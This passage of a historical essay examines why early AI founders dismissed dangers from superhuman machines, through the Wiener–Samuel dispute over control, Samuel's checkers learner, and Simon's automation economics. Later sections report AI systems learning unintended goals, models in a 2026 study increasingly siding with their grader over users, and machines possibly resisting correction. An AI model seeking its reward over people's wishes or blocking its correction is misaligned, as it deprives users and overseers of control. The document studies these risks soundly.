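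Unemployment was the most familiar of these. *Computers and Automation* (1961) printed an exchange in its April issue between the consultant John Diebold, who had called automation a national resource and no cause for fear, and Victor Paschkis, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia. Paschkis replied that nearly all of Diebold's six reasons for automating came down to saving labour, and that a country that saved labour would have to produce more or work less. He thought it ought to share any extra goods with poorer countries, and would have to teach people what to do with any extra leisure. Diebold blamed unemployment on the economy growing too slowly. At a public panel printed as Caltech's *Computers and Humanity* (1965), a vice president of General Electric discussed unemployment as one of the questions people most often asked about computers.

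The injury to human pride was harder to measure. Hong argues that people had long believed reason made them human, and that as machines began to reason, people came to believe feelings did instead.

David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler stated the fear about decisions most fully, in an article in *Science*. In one of their examples, a computer plots a highway's route from physical factors. The calculation may leave out whether the road will be ugly, and the answer is so neat that nobody thinks to ask. They also feared that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally making the judgements. They argued that, until people knew better what they wanted from machines, mechanised systems should not act on human ones without human judgement in between. Because it combined a warning with a call for restraint, the article was closer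 to an alarm than anything the founders had published.

People also imagined machines that took control outright. By 1961 a comic poem had described thinking machines that menaced mankind and might make mincemeat of Wieners, a pun on Norbert Wiener. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus* (1970) followed. Hong connects much of this to nuclear weapons, since people feared that a small fault in a computerised system could start a war. Residents of Pomona, California, had seen missile tests open their automatic garage doors, and wondered whether opening the doors might launch a missile.

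### Which fears the founders took up

In his 1960 essay on the corporation, Simon went straight from his forecast about work to the occupations that people would keep.

The discussions at MIT in the spring of 1961 gave the founders a natural opening to ask what would happen after human-level machines. *Computers and the world of the future* (Greenberger, 1962) collects the lectures from that series, which MIT's School of Industrial Management sponsored for the institute's centenary. Minsky made his 1961 forecast in the discussions there, and he and McCarthy argued against Pierce. The book was first published as *Management and the Computer of the Future*, but the discussion ranged well beyond management, with Pierce and his opponents arguing about what machines would ever be able to do.

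Newell and Simon directly addressed the fear about pride but did little to ease it. They told Burck that a man is no more or less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth and his experience programs him after that. The close of the 1957 speech and Minsky's 1966 essay were also mainly about what people would do and think of themselves once machines had overtaken them. The founders' remarks on superhuman machines came closer to this public fear than to any other.

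The founders had much less to do with the fear about computers making decisions, at least in Burck's article. The warnings there came from Johnson and Kobler and from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, none of whom was a founder. Neisser objected that computer intelligence was shallow. He said a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer will deal only with what its programmer anticipated.

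### Did jobs crowd out control?

A plausible excuse for the founders is that people kept asking them about unemployment, a present-day question that politicians cared about and economists had tools to answer. Even in Darrach's otherwise lurid *Life* article, the danger Simon reportedly described was that masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure".

The excuse is weak, though. Burck covered unemployment in a single paragraph, because his series had already dealt with it, and gave the rest of a long article to the other two fears. He asked Samuel, Simon and Minsky about intelligent machines, so they had a chance to raise the question of control. Minsky discussed that question in his 1966 essay, while the argument about automation was still going on. And some of the founders' writing was about neither subject. In a paper by Simon and Newell, published in the same issue of Computers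 and Automation in which Paschkis and Diebold argued about jobs, research, if anything, crowded out the question of control. Simon and Newell explained the General Problem Solver and then used it to account for how a small child learns to pronounce "dog".

A better explanation may be that the public debate about control was mostly about computers that weren't intelligent enough, rather than ones that might match or surpass people. Johnson, Kobler and Neisser feared computers too stupid for the decisions people gave them. A cleverer computer should reassure anyone with that fear. Burck drew this conclusion, arguing that if a computer ever bettered human brainpower, its judgements would be superior too, and the fear of handing decisions to it would be academic.

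That inference has a gap, because a machine can be better than people at finding means and still pursue an end that no person would choose. In an example Wiener published in *Science* in 1960, which Hong retells, a machine that plays nuclear war by its programmed rules could pursue a nominal victory at the cost of human survival. It would do more harm by playing well than by playing badly. Burck did not make this point in his article four years later, and no founder quoted there corrected him.

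### What is left of Bostrom's claim

Bostrom wrote that the pioneers "mostly" did not contemplate machines beyond human level. This is wrong as a count, because three of the five founders did: Simon and Newell in 1957, and Minsky in 1961 and, at more length, in 1966. Samuel is in a sense a fourth, since he described machines designing more powerful machines, but he argued that people would stay ahead. Denying the second premise can explain his calm, but not that of the other three.

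Bostrom also charges that the founders gave "no lip service" to safety. As worded, this is false of Minsky, whose half-sentence about keeping control is lip service almost by definition. The charge is much more accurate about the 1957 speech, in which Simon spoke of superior machines and did not raise safety at all.

The founders can still be faulted for how little attention they gave the subject. They would spend years on how a program should choose its next move in a logic proof, but on machines more intelligent than themselves they offered only a few lines at the end of a speech, some remarks to a reporter and one paragraph in a magazine. None of them used those lines to work out what such a machine would do, or what its makers ought to do first. Their "speculation muscle", as Bostrom calls it, tired only after they had imagined machines beyond human level, so something other than a failure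 to imagine such machines must have kept Simon, Newell and Minsky calm.

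## The assumption that a programmed machine stays under control

A founder who foresaw machines more intelligent than himself could still be calm if he took for granted that they would obey their programmers. This assumption got into print because Norbert Wiener attacked it in *Science* in May 1960, using Samuel's checkers program as his main example, and Samuel defended it in the same journal four months later.

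### Wiener's argument

Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting entirely a popular belief about machines. People said that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, and concluded that its makers would always control it and could step in at any time to change what it was doing. He argued against this belief from three premises.

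1. Learning machines find strategies that their makers did not foresee.
2. Machines can act faster than people can work out what they are doing, so nobody may know in time that someone ought to stop them.
3. Machines pursue the goal as someone stated it, which may not be the goal he meant.

If all three are true, a machine could do great harm that nobody intended, even though someone had a hand on the switch.

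As evidence that machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, Wiener cited Samuel's program, which could beat Samuel. He granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they could build, but a machine could work so fast that it finished its task long before they did. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Likewise, the power to stop a machine is useless to an operator who does not know it needs stopping.

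Wiener illustrated the gap between stated and intended goals with stories about magic, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one "which we really desire".

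Wiener's examples vary in quality. He wrote that learning machines escape "the completely effective control" of their makers, but Samuel had lost only the ability to beat his checkers program and could still stop it whenever he liked. The bottle factory is also a poor illustration of speed, since anyone who walked through the warehouse would see the bottles piling up. The machine for fighting a nuclear war is a much better one, because the damage would be complete before anyone could inspect it.

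None of this requires a human-level machine. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than any machine at some level "for a long time at least". He was even more doubtful in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. When asked whether machines might learn more than man, he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He expected much less of machines than Simon or Minsky did, but he worried much more about them. He thought the danger would grow as machines improved. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

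### Samuel's reply

Samuel called his answer a refutation. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints its central claims. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that man's will is an illusion and his actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

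Samuel thus reaffirmed, almost word for word, the belief Wiener had set out to reject. His remark about genies also misses the point of Wiener's fairy tales. The magic in them is dangerous because it grants wishes literally, and a machine without a will would follow instructions at least as literally. But Wiener had also written that the dominance of the machine was coming "nearer and nearer", and had compared machines to clever slaves who end up running their masters. Both passages make it sound as if machines would want something for themselves, so Samuel's objection does apply to them.

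By allowing for "subsidiary intentions," Samuel concedes that a machine may acquire aims its programmer never listed, so long as it derives them by the programmer's rules. His own program is the clearest example of how far such aims can stray from what the programmer had in mind.

### One lesson at checkers

The program looked several moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would also play well. The score was a sum of features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. The learning version used a piece-advantage term and 16 other features at a time, drawn from a list of 38. A version with three features and invented numbers is enough to show how it learned:

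score = 10P + 4M + 1C

P is the machine's advantage in pieces, M is its advantage in mobility (how many more moves it has available than its opponent), and C is its advantage in central squares. Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself, but the program could change the other weights as it learned.

Suppose the machine is level on pieces, two behind on mobility and three ahead in the centre. The score is 0 − 8 + 3 = −5. Each side moves, the program looks ahead again, and it now finds that it can win a piece with the other features unchanged. That gives 10 − 8 + 3 = +5. The difference between the two scores, which Samuel called delta, is +10, so the earlier score was too pessimistic. The program therefore gives more weight to the feature that counted in its favour, the centre, and less to the one that counted against it, mobility. Samuel's rule for the size of the change was complicated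 and used a running record of how each feature had agreed with delta. If each weight simply moves by two, the formula becomes:

score = 10P + 2M + 3C

The earlier position now scores 0 − 4 + 9 = +5, which matches the score the program found by looking ahead. In the next game, the program has to choose between two moves.

| Move | P | M | C | Score before the lesson | Score after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
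| Keep its pieces mobile | 0 | +3 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Give up a piece for the centre | −1 | +1 | +5 | −1 | 7 |

Before the lesson, the program would have kept its pieces mobile, but now it sacrifices one. Nobody wrote that move into it, and an onlooker might think it had stopped valuing pieces, although the weight on pieces is still 10. Holding the centre has become what Samuel called a subsidiary intention. Samuel would be right that the sacrifice followed from his instructions, and Wiener would be right that Samuel had not foreseen it, because a program can make unforeseen moves while its goal stays fixed.

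The real program was much harder to predict than this. Samuel trained it by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. After Alpha had failed a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero in case it was stuck. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed, so that what had counted as a strength now counted as a weakness. Samuel called the learning surprisingly fast but "quite erratic and none too stable".

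Now suppose Samuel had got the sign of the fixed term wrong, and the formula was −10P + 2M + 3C. Keeping the pieces mobile still scores 6, but giving one up scores 10 + 2 + 15 = 27. Samuel wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that learning could only make it better at that game. Learning can't correct the error because the program uses the faulty term to evaluate what it has learned, so a fixed goal is no protection if the programmer chose it badly.

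Even with the right sign, piece advantage is only a stand-in for the goal of checkers, which is to leave the opponent unable to move, usually by capturing pieces. Samuel also described a flaw in his learning method in a footnote. The program adjusted its scoring so that its present score would agree with its later one, and it could do this perfectly by counting the squares on the board. The count is always 64, so delta would always be zero, and the scores would not distinguish good moves from bad ones. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage. So in 1959 he had already described a machine that could satisfy its instructions completely without achieving their purpose. A year later he assured Wiener's readers that a machine's intentions are those of its programmer.

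### Three meanings of "it only does what it is told"

Someone who says that a machine only does what it is told may mean that it has no goals of its own, that its behaviour is predictable, or that it does what we want. A machine can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Samuel had good reason to deny that his program had goals of its own, since he had supplied the goal and the learning did not change it. But knowing where a goal came from does not show what will happen when the machine pursues it. A guided missile has no goals of its own either, yet it still endangers the people in a town its crew has mistaken for a target.

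Samuel did not explicitly claim that he could predict the program, though a reader could easily take "nothing comes out which has not been put in" that way. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in August 1963, Wiener granted that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but this did not mean the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty beating the machine, and for a considerable period he could not. This argument has a small gap, since a player may know what his opponent will do and still not find the move that beats it. But Samuel's own record of the changing weights supports Wiener's conclusion. Samuel could explain the rule by which the weights changed, but he could not have said beforehand which feature would end up with the largest weight.

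Samuel's reply is weakest on whether the machine does what we want. He identified the machine's intentions with the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", but Wiener was worried about the intentions a programmer never thinks to specify. In *God and Golem* he retold a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for £200. They get the money as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. They had not thought to specify that he should stay alive. Wiener made the same point about war machines to U.S. News & World Report, saying that if you set the criterion for winning, you had better be sure it is what you really want "and not a formalization of what you want".

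Samuel could have replied that programmers correct their mistakes. A programmer who had reversed the sign on piece advantage would notice in the first game and change it back. Samuel made many such corrections. When opponents' bad play kept misleading the program, he changed how it learned from apparent good luck. When new features became dominant on too little evidence, he had the program introduce one every 32 moves instead of every eight. Someone who can watch a machine, understand what is going wrong and fix it does not have to state his purpose perfectly the first time. Most programming works like this, so it was reasonable to assume that the machines of 1960 would stay under control.

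The assumption stops being reasonable when a mistake shows up late, does too much damage or leaves no time to act. All three are true of the war machine Wiener described. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and they might discover an error in the rules only by fighting a real war. In *God and Golem*, Wiener argued that failsafe devices would not be enough, because they help only against a danger that someone has already recognised.

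Correction also works only if the machine doesn't prevent it. Samuel's checkers program could not stop him from changing a sign. A machine that could act in the world might be able to stop such changes, and doing so might help it reach its goals, since most goals are easier to reach if nobody replaces them. Good later made his hopes for a superhuman machine conditional on its being docile, whereas Samuel thought any machine would be docile.

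So the dispute was about whether people would have the time and knowledge to correct a mistake. Samuel mostly did not address this question, arguing instead about whether the machine has a will.

### Must the teacher understand more than the machine?

Samuel (1962) kept to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for social scientists, which declared the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. Strick van Linschoten (2021), in *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'*, quotes a passage from the same essay that is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. In it, Samuel proposed that a machine should test how well its current weights performed and then alter them to improve the performance, a procedure he thought could be "made entirely automatic". A person still has to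 decide what counts as good performance, but the scheme is attractive because nobody has to supply the weights. In 1959 he had recommended machine learning because it would save much of the effort of detailed programming, and it can do so only if the machine works out things that the programmer did not put in.

In 1964 he argued to Burck that instructing a machine takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine will have. If true, this would fill the gap in his earlier reply, because people who understood intelligence that well might also be able to foresee what their machine would do and state its goals properly. He himself concluded that man's ability to control a mechanical brain would increase to the extent that man increased his own understanding.

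Samuel had lost to his own program, which already counted against this argument. His 1959 paper also shows how little he had needed to understand about checkers to write it. He could not program some of the concepts that experts used because he had been unable to define them, and he discovered other features more or less by accident. He wrote that apparently no one knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper set of features that did not overlap, so he used a long, redundant list and hoped it included everything important. The program still became a better-than-average player.

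Wiener agreed with Samuel that control depends on understanding. He had written in 1960 that, to ward off disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machines' performance. Samuel thought this would happen automatically, because nobody could build the next machine without first understanding more. Wiener thought it might well not happen and that people would have to work for it. They disagreed largely about whether people can build a machine they do not understand.

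Samuel (1981) looked back on the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a file dated March 1981. He was commenting on Wiener's 1952 paper of the same name, in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Samuel approved of that paper but regretted what came after it. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that it was an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

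The note weakens Samuel's case in one respect. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, a belief that had turned out to be wrong. Computers had grown far faster, cheaper and more complex, and manufacturers would soon be able to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. If Wiener's calm rested on a mistake about what machines could do, he had good reason to give it up. Samuel also quoted him as saying in 1952 that the dangers of the machine came from human stupidity in material form, not from "an independent will". So even when he was calm, Wiener saw a danger that did not depend on machines having a will, and Samuel's denial that they have one does not address it.

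Twenty-one years without a disaster is evidence that fears about the machines of those years were unjustified. It is weak evidence against Wiener's warning, which concerned learning machines in charge of fast and irreversible decisions, because by 1981 people had put few such machines in charge of anything.

### The obedient slave

Critics of artificial intelligence also often said that a computer can only do what its programmer tells it to. They concluded that it could not be intelligent, since any intelligence in its behaviour must be the programmer's. Paul Armer, who headed the computer department at RAND, called this the "obedient slave argument", and defenders of the field rejected it.

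Newell and Simon did not deny that a computer follows its program. They told Burck that an intelligent program would make the machine's actions depend on its task and its own progress, rather than call for "stereotyped and repetitive behavior". A defence of the field reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) contains this passage, followed by the stronger claim that it is wrong to conclude that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that "this astute gentleman" can accurately predict its behaviour.

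Researchers therefore told sceptics about machine intelligence that programmers can't predict their programs, while Samuel told Wiener that nothing comes out which has not been put in. Samuel had made both arguments. In 1959 he had offered his program, which could outplay him, as a convincing demonstration for people who did not believe that machines can learn.

A machine may constantly surprise its programmer and still have no goal except the one he gave it, as the sacrifice in the checkers example shows. Samuel seems to have believed this. He accepted that his program could beat him, and he scoffed to Burck at the idea of a machine having a will. But this view is not very reassuring. Once Samuel grants that the programmer can't predict the machine, the only claim he has left is that its goal came from a person, which is also true of give-away checkers.

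Newell and Simon could not have taken even this much reassurance from Samuel. His closing argument against Wiener relied on the absurdity of regarding man's actions as mechanical, but Simon more or less accepted that they are. He told Burck that the General Problem Solver's techniques showed how free human behaviour could be the product of "a complex but finite and determinate set of laws". If people also run on programs, then following a program does not make anything safe, since people do a great deal of harm.

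Newell and Simon may have assumed for some other reason that machines would stay under control, but they don't give one in their best-known statements. Minsky apparently did not assume it, since in 1966 he treated whether people could keep control as an open question. The assumption explains well why Samuel raised no alarm, since he stated it outright and went on defending it for two decades.

### When the machine learns its goal

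Samuel's defence depends on the fact that he wrote the goal by hand and kept it out of the learning. In 1959 he contrasted his method with what he called the neural-net approach, in which a researcher trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He expected that approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought it was a long way from practical use. The brain-like machine he treated as an exception in 1964 would have been a network of this kind.

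Today's language models come from the neural-net approach. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The code has no line like the piece-advantage term that states what the model should aim for. If the finished model pursues anything, it learned to do so in training.

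Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward, so nothing in training distinguished them. The program learned a goal the researchers had not intended, without any malfunction.

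The same thing can happen with the judge that does the scoring. Wiener had recommended such a judge in *God and Golem*. He thought nobody could write formal rules for a good translation, so the best hope was for an expert human translator to act as critic and teach the machine by exercises. But a machine may learn to satisfy the critic instead of learning to translate well. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the critic rewards what people want.

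*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether a model sides with its grader or with its users or developers. Researchers continue the model's training on synthetic documents, which teach it that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. They then count how often it sides with each. Without this conflict, the model's motive would be unclear. The paper gives the example of a model that has learned only that its grader favours one way of writing a loop in a computer program. If the model starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

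The team applied the test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The researchers had to run an experiment to find out which intention the training had produced, which is hard to reconcile with Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance". The result does not show that the machine has a will in Samuel's sense or how a model behaves after safety training, and the researchers set up the conflict themselves.

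Samuel might have answered that the grader's score was the instruction and the model was following it. But even if the model has no goals of its own and does exactly what its developers told it to do, its users still don't get what they want.

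## The expectation that the results would be good

Samuel stayed calm because he thought a machine would carry out its programmer's intentions. A founder could also stay calm because he expected to like the results, whether or not the machines obeyed. If he expected intelligent machines to do good, he had less reason to care who controlled them than someone who relied only on obedience, since an obedient machine would also obey a tyrant.

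The benevolence assumption covers four different beliefs, and a founder could hold any of them without the others:

1. More intelligence brings better judgement.
2. The people who use the machines will use them well.
3. Technology does more good than harm overall.
4. It would be acceptable for machines to take humanity's place.

Simon did more than any other founder to support the belief that technology in general has good results. He applied it to jobs and wages, arguing in detail that automation would leave workers better off.

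### Simon's economics of automation

Simon made his case in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), where he called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, he meant that he expected computers to do revolutionary things in solving problems and making decisions, but not to disrupt the economy much.

In his first chapter, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through, Simon asked why computers wouldn't take people's jobs as engines had taken horses' jobs. He answered that the supply of horses depended on the market and soon fell when demand did, which doesn't necessarily happen with people. He therefore treated the supply of labour as fixed and asked what would happen to wages.

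He imagined an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Its price is 1. Making one unit takes an amount of labour *a*, at wage *w*, and an amount of capital *b*, which costs 1 + *r* per unit, where *r* is the rate of interest. The value of the output equals the cost of making it:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and interest is 10 per cent. Then 0.5w + 0.55 = 1, and the wage is 0.9. If an invention cuts the capital per unit to 0.4, the wage rises to 1.12, although each unit takes as much labour as before. If it cuts the labour per unit to 0.4 instead, the wage rises to 1.125. Workers get the whole gain in both cases, because savers still accept 10 per cent. Simon concluded that while the interest rate stays constant, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages".

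A lot depends on that condition. Suppose an automated process needs 0.2 of labour and 0.7 of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.95, so firms adopt it. If interest stays at 10 per cent, the wage rises to 1.15. But if the rush to build machines makes capital scarce and drives interest up to 20 per cent, the wage falls to 0.8. Simon recognised this exception and thought it was the only way technology could lower wages. In a comment on the Digitopoly article, Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned Simon's result by dropping the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same rate.

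The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed the book in March 1966 and had a different worry. Simon had forecast an average family income of $28,000 soon after 2000. Heilbroner extended the same growth to $112,000 by 2045 and wrote that without some ceiling on demand the economy would become "a collective vomitorium" (quoted in Akst's *Automation Anxiety*).

Simon (1966) replied by letter that people, "given a little advance warning", could think up reasonable ways to spend the money. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical advance, which he took as proof that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He ended by complaining that the "bogeyman of automation" used up worry that people should save for real problems, such as population, poverty, the bomb and "our own neuroses".

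The letter is unusually direct evidence of what Simon thought worth worrying about. It was about jobs, so he wasn't dismissing every possible danger from machines, but he didn't list any either. His reasons also fit badly with his forecasts. During the half century he cited, machines had taken over only part of the work. He told Heilbroner that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's, and he gave an average income for 1986. Yet in 1960 he had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which would make 1986 unlike any year in his evidence.

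### When the machine is better at everything

Simon thought people would have jobs even then, because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains it with two people, one better than the other at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient to give the weaker one all the secretarial work, if the stronger one's lead is bigger in management. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* gives Simon's version, that there can be full employment for people and machines however productive each is.

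Suppose a firm has one machine and one worker, each available eight hours a day. It has to make 40 deliveries a day and can sell every report it writes.

| | Reports per hour | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Worker | 1 | 5 |

The machine is better than the worker at both making deliveries and writing reports. On its own, it would spend four hours a day on the deliveries and write 80 reports in the other four. If the worker makes the deliveries, which takes him all day, the machine can write 160 reports. Hiring him therefore adds 80 reports a day, ten times as many as he could write himself. He stays employed because, in the time each takes to make one delivery, the machine could write two reports and he could write only a fifth of one.

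Simon wrote in 1960, as Langlois quotes him, that people had kept their greatest advantage in the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, in the flexible use of senses and hands, and in legs that could cross rough ground. Langlois thought in 2002 that the essay had held up remarkably well. But a machine that could do any work would also be a flexible, general-purpose problem solver. Comparative advantage would still leave people some work, but perhaps not work that relied on thinking.

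### What the argument leaves out

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The firm in the example might pay the worker up to the value of 80 reports, but only if it can't get a second machine. If it can rent one, his day's work is worth four hours of machine time, because a machine would need that long to make his 40 deliveries. With machine time at $20 an hour, he can earn at most $80 a day. If the price falls to 50 cents an hour, he can earn at most $2 a day, even though he still has a comparative advantage in deliveries.

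Wiener made an early version of this objection in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in a passage that Language Log reprints. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and said that anyone who competed with slave labour had to accept its conditions. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own. Sixteen years later Simon could fairly point to the employment figures, which showed that Wiener had been wrong about the machines of the 1950s and 1960s. Those machines couldn't do most jobs.

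Later critics focused on the fact that a firm can copy a machine but not its best surgeon. *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009) argues that firms will keep copying machines until the machines have taken all the available work. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, thought that if workers accepted a drastic wage cut, it would hold off labour-saving machines only for a time, and that in many operations "even dirt-cheap labor" couldn't compete with them.

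Simon's equation gives a similar answer if one takes his 1960 forecast literally and supposes a process that needs no labour. If that process uses 0.7 of capital, then at 10 per cent interest it costs only 0.77 to make something worth 1, so investors will keep building until interest reaches about 43 per cent and the profit disappears. The interest rate then can't stay constant, which is what had protected wages. At 43 per cent, firms can afford to use the original process only if the wage falls from 0.9 to about 0.57. If the labour-free process improves until it needs just 0.5 of capital, the same amount as the original process, labour adds nothing and the wage falls to zero. In a real economy with many goods, workers could move to other jobs, but comparative advantage implies only that such jobs exist, not what they pay.

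None of this makes low wages inevitable. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a toy model in which people stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely if the technology that makes them more productive improves fast enough relative to full automation. But if that technology improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year while automation advances by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

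Simon's argument also has no bearing on whether people could control the machines. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain by trading, but it assumes that each will keep what it owns and bargain for the rest. A machine powerful enough to take what it wanted would have no need to hire anyone. Simon was writing about jobs, so it would be unfair to blame him for leaving this out. But even if he was right on every point against Heilbroner, his argument gives no reason to think a superhuman machine would be safe.

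### Would more intelligent machines judge better?

Among the founders, McCarthy came closest to sharing Burck's view that a cleverer machine would judge better. In 1972 he hoped that artificial intelligence would help people understand the consequences of policies, but he was describing better advice, and people would still choose what they wanted.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser had already given reasons to doubt that intelligence and judgement go together. Burck reported his view that human thought has three characteristics missing from every existing or proposed program. It develops as the person grows, it is inseparable from feelings, and it serves many motives at once, even when the person thinks he is concentrating on one thing. A computer was "shallowly motivated". Neisser thought this didn't matter in technical work, where it is fairly simple to tell whether a solution is good, but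 mattered a great deal in moral, military and government decisions, where people's standards are as subtle as their motives.

Samuel's scoring formula for checkers shows how motivation can be shallow, since anything without a term in the formula has no effect on the score. This does little harm in checkers, but a formula for deciding which hospitals to close might have no term for the fear of dying far from home. A more intelligent machine would be better at raising its score, but its formula would still lack that term. Progress might well resolve Neisser's other complaint, about situations the programmer hadn't anticipated, but it wouldn't necessarily make the motives less shallow.

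An unnamed researcher told Burck that a computer could be made to do a lot of things, "including acting just as foolishly as any human being". Burck took him to mean that nobody would want to burden a machine with people's useless mental baggage, and that its great merit was to think accurately, free of irrelevant emotions and immoral drives. This is probably the best argument for expecting machines to have better judgement than people. Plenty of bad decisions come from vanity, fear or greed, and a machine without them might be fairer than a minister or a general. But removing bad motives doesn't supply good ones, and Neisser doubted that anyone would soon find a way to program those. He conceded that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, though that is little comfort if a machine has far more power than any person.

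### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

The most public challenge to the founders came from a colleague, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s he had written a simple program that imitated a therapist's conversation, and it disturbed him how much people read into it. He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) recounts that he condemned AI researchers for failing to question their impact on humanity. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his argument that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

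Weizenbaum (1975) had already singled out Simon in an essay the year before. Simon had written that an ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that its behaviour looks complex largely because its surroundings are. Weizenbaum treated this as a clear case of scientists deliberately simplifying reality and then accepting the simplified picture as complete. If people are simple in the same way, as Simon went on to suggest, there is less about them that a machine could fail to capture.

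McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book, and Weizenbaum replied in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), he denied having said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He objected that a computer would learn from different experiences than a person does, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. This is close to Neisser's point and would also apply to superhuman machines.

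Judging by the passages that Weizenbaum quotes, McCarthy put much of his effort into questioning Weizenbaum's motives. He repeatedly traced the book to "new left" ideology and warned outsiders that quarrels over appointments at MIT lay behind it. He agreed that computers shouldn't do things that nobody should do, but saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and asked what they lost in the process. McCarthy also found one of Weizenbaum's moral pronouncements "menacing", because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it, and he warned that priests gather around any potential centre of power. So he did think about abuse of power, though here he feared it from moralists. Weizenbaum was an angry opponent and may have picked the passages that showed McCarthy at his narrowest.

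McCarthy's talk *The Real Computer Revolution*, in a file dated February 1980, gives a better idea of his attitude to technology. McCarthy (1980) said that the computer revolution hadn't happened yet, and that technology had been changing daily life more slowly since about 1930. Anyone who believes this will naturally worry more about too little technology than too much.

Michie also attacked the book, in a review that Powell quotes. He wrote that he believed reason, the growth of knowledge and the technological extension of human powers were "on balance, forces for good", and that a committed scientist who agreed would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". The quoted passage gives no evidence for this belief. Michie knew the other side, since in 1972 he had chosen a paper by Weizenbaum for a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence. By writing "on balance", he also admitted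 that technology does some harm. But a good record for technology as a whole is little evidence about any one invention. Even if printing and vaccines have done enormous good, a superhuman machine could still do enough harm to outweigh it all.

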